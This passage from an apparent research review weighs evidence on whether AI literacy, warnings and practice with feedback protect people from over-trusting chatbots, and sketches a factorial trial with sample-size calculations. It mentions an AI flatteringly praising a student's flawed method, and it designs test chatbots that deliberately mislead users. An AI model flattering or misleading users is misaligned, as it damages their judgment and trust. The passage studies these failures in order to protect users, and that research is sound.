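The evidence for this is thin. Komissarov taught an online programming course to 57 students, but had no control group and did not measure how well they judged AI answers before and after. The paper describes two students. One let the AI design a whole application, which then failed during a live demonstration. The student found this "humiliating" and afterwards planned the structure personally, using the AI only for individual functions. The AI enthusiastically praised the other student's statistical method, but a classmate then found a basic flaw in it. That student began asking the AI what was wrong with an approach before asking whether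 it was good.

These habits are sensible, but two stories can't show that the failures caused them or that other students learned the same lesson. Komissarov acknowledges the risk of having noticed mainly the cases that fit the theory and presents the paper as a proposal for others to test.

The comparison with McGuire is also weaker than it looks. McGuire's supporting arguments gave students more reasons to believe something they already believed, while a statement that chatbots invent facts is closer to a forewarning. Reading about an attack and its refutation protected the inoculated students without their being fooled first. McGuire's results therefore support including examples and rebuttals in a lesson, but not making students experience a failure.

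Jones and colleagues' experiment provides better evidence for learning from experience. People followed an inaccurate chatbot much less often if they learned the correct answer after each conversation. The feedback seems essential, because users can't learn from an error they never discover. In AI Watchdog's trial, a writing exercise without that kind of feedback added almost no benefit beyond the briefing, though the groups were too small to rule out a moderate one.

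A course built around chatbot failures could keep students from becoming too suspicious by including tasks where the chatbot is right and students lose marks for rejecting its answer. Komissarov also admits that the course teaches people to use AI better but does little about emotional attachment. Understanding how a model works might reduce attachment, but Komissarov knows of no direct evidence that it does.

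### Does AI literacy protect people?

If understanding AI protects people from over-trusting it, those who know more about it should rely on it more selectively. Two studies suggest that people who think they know more are no more selective than others.

In Yazan and colleagues' experiment, participants rated how familiar they were with seven items related to AI. Those with higher ratings trusted the assistant's competence less, but were more likely to follow it against the experts (β = 0.176, p = 0.008). About 57% of participants who had first approved the budget changed their minds. Based on the statistical model, this would rise to roughly 66% for someone whose familiarity rating was one standard deviation higher.

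This doesn't show that they over-relied on the assistant, because the researchers made up both sides' opinions and neither the experts nor the assistant had the right answer. Self-rated literacy also didn't clearly predict how much people's confidence in the experts fell, so the result depends on the measure of influence.

The other study, Aalto University's *AI use makes us overestimate our cognitive performance*, used questions that had correct answers. In two experiments, about 500 people worked on logic questions from the LSAT, some of them with ChatGPT. ChatGPT users did better than the others but overestimated how well they had done, even though the researchers offered extra money for accurate estimates. People who considered themselves more AI-literate overestimated more. Most users entered only one prompt per question, which gave them few chances to discover a mistake.

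Neither study included any teaching, so neither shows that lessons make people rely on AI more or become overconfident. People who are confident in general may rate both their knowledge and their performance highly. People's ratings of their own literacy can also differ from what they know. Yazan and colleagues cite research that used objective tests and found the opposite pattern, with less knowledgeable people more receptive to AI.

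The findings are still a reason for caution, and they fit those of Puppart and Aru and of Clerc and colleagues, who found that students' opinions of their own AI knowledge were a poor guide to their decisions. Researchers who test a lesson should therefore also check whether it makes people overconfident.

### A trial that could separate the approaches

The most direct test would randomly assign people to one of four groups:

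- a mechanism explanation;
- a tactic warning;
- both;
- neither.

The explanation would not mention persuasion, and the warning would not mention training or prompts. Everyone would read two texts of the same length, with an unrelated text replacing any missing message, so that no group spent longer reading than another.

The number of people needed in each group depends on the smallest effect worth detecting. For an 80% chance of detecting an effect of d at the usual level of significance, it is:

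people per group = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² / d²

For d = 0.15, this comes to about 700 people per group, or 2,800 in total. Ibrahim and colleagues recruited that many for their banner experiment for the same reason, and had 2,610 left after dropouts and exclusions. A new trial would need to recruit about 750 per group to finish with 700. The table shows the effects a trial of that size could detect.

| Question | Smallest effect with an 80% chance of detection (d) |
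|---|---|
| Is one message better than no message? | 0.15 |
| Does adding a message help, averaged over people with and without the other one? | 0.11 |
| Is one message better than the other? | 0.15 |
| Is the effect of both messages different from the sum of their separate effects? | 0.21 |

A factorial design uses participants efficiently because half of them get each message. But the trial might still not show which message works better. If the true effects were 0.15 and 0.10, telling them apart would take about 6,300 people per group. A trial of 2,800 people could rule out a large difference, and if it did, developers might as well choose the shorter message.

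Each participant would then have six short conversations in random order. Two would be about a political question, two about a personal dispute and two about questions with a factual answer. In each pair, one chatbot would mislead the user and the other would be honest. The researchers could compare how often people accepted good and bad advice, and check whether the message that worked better depended on the target. Since people might learn from one conversation to the next, the researchers should also analyse each person's first conversation separately.

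The same trial could test Komissarov's proposal. Half of each group would practise on a mix of right and wrong chatbot answers, with feedback, and the other half would do an unrelated exercise. This would create eight groups of 350, but comparing practice with no practice would still involve 1,400 people on each side, enough to detect an average effect of about d = 0.11 without recruiting anyone extra.

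The effect would be harder to detect after a month. If half of an initial effect of 0.15 had faded, even the comparison between two groups of 1,400 people would probably not detect the rest. The researchers could recruit more people or, more cheaply, test whether practice slows the fading, since the inoculation studies found large differences between people who had practised and people who hadn't.
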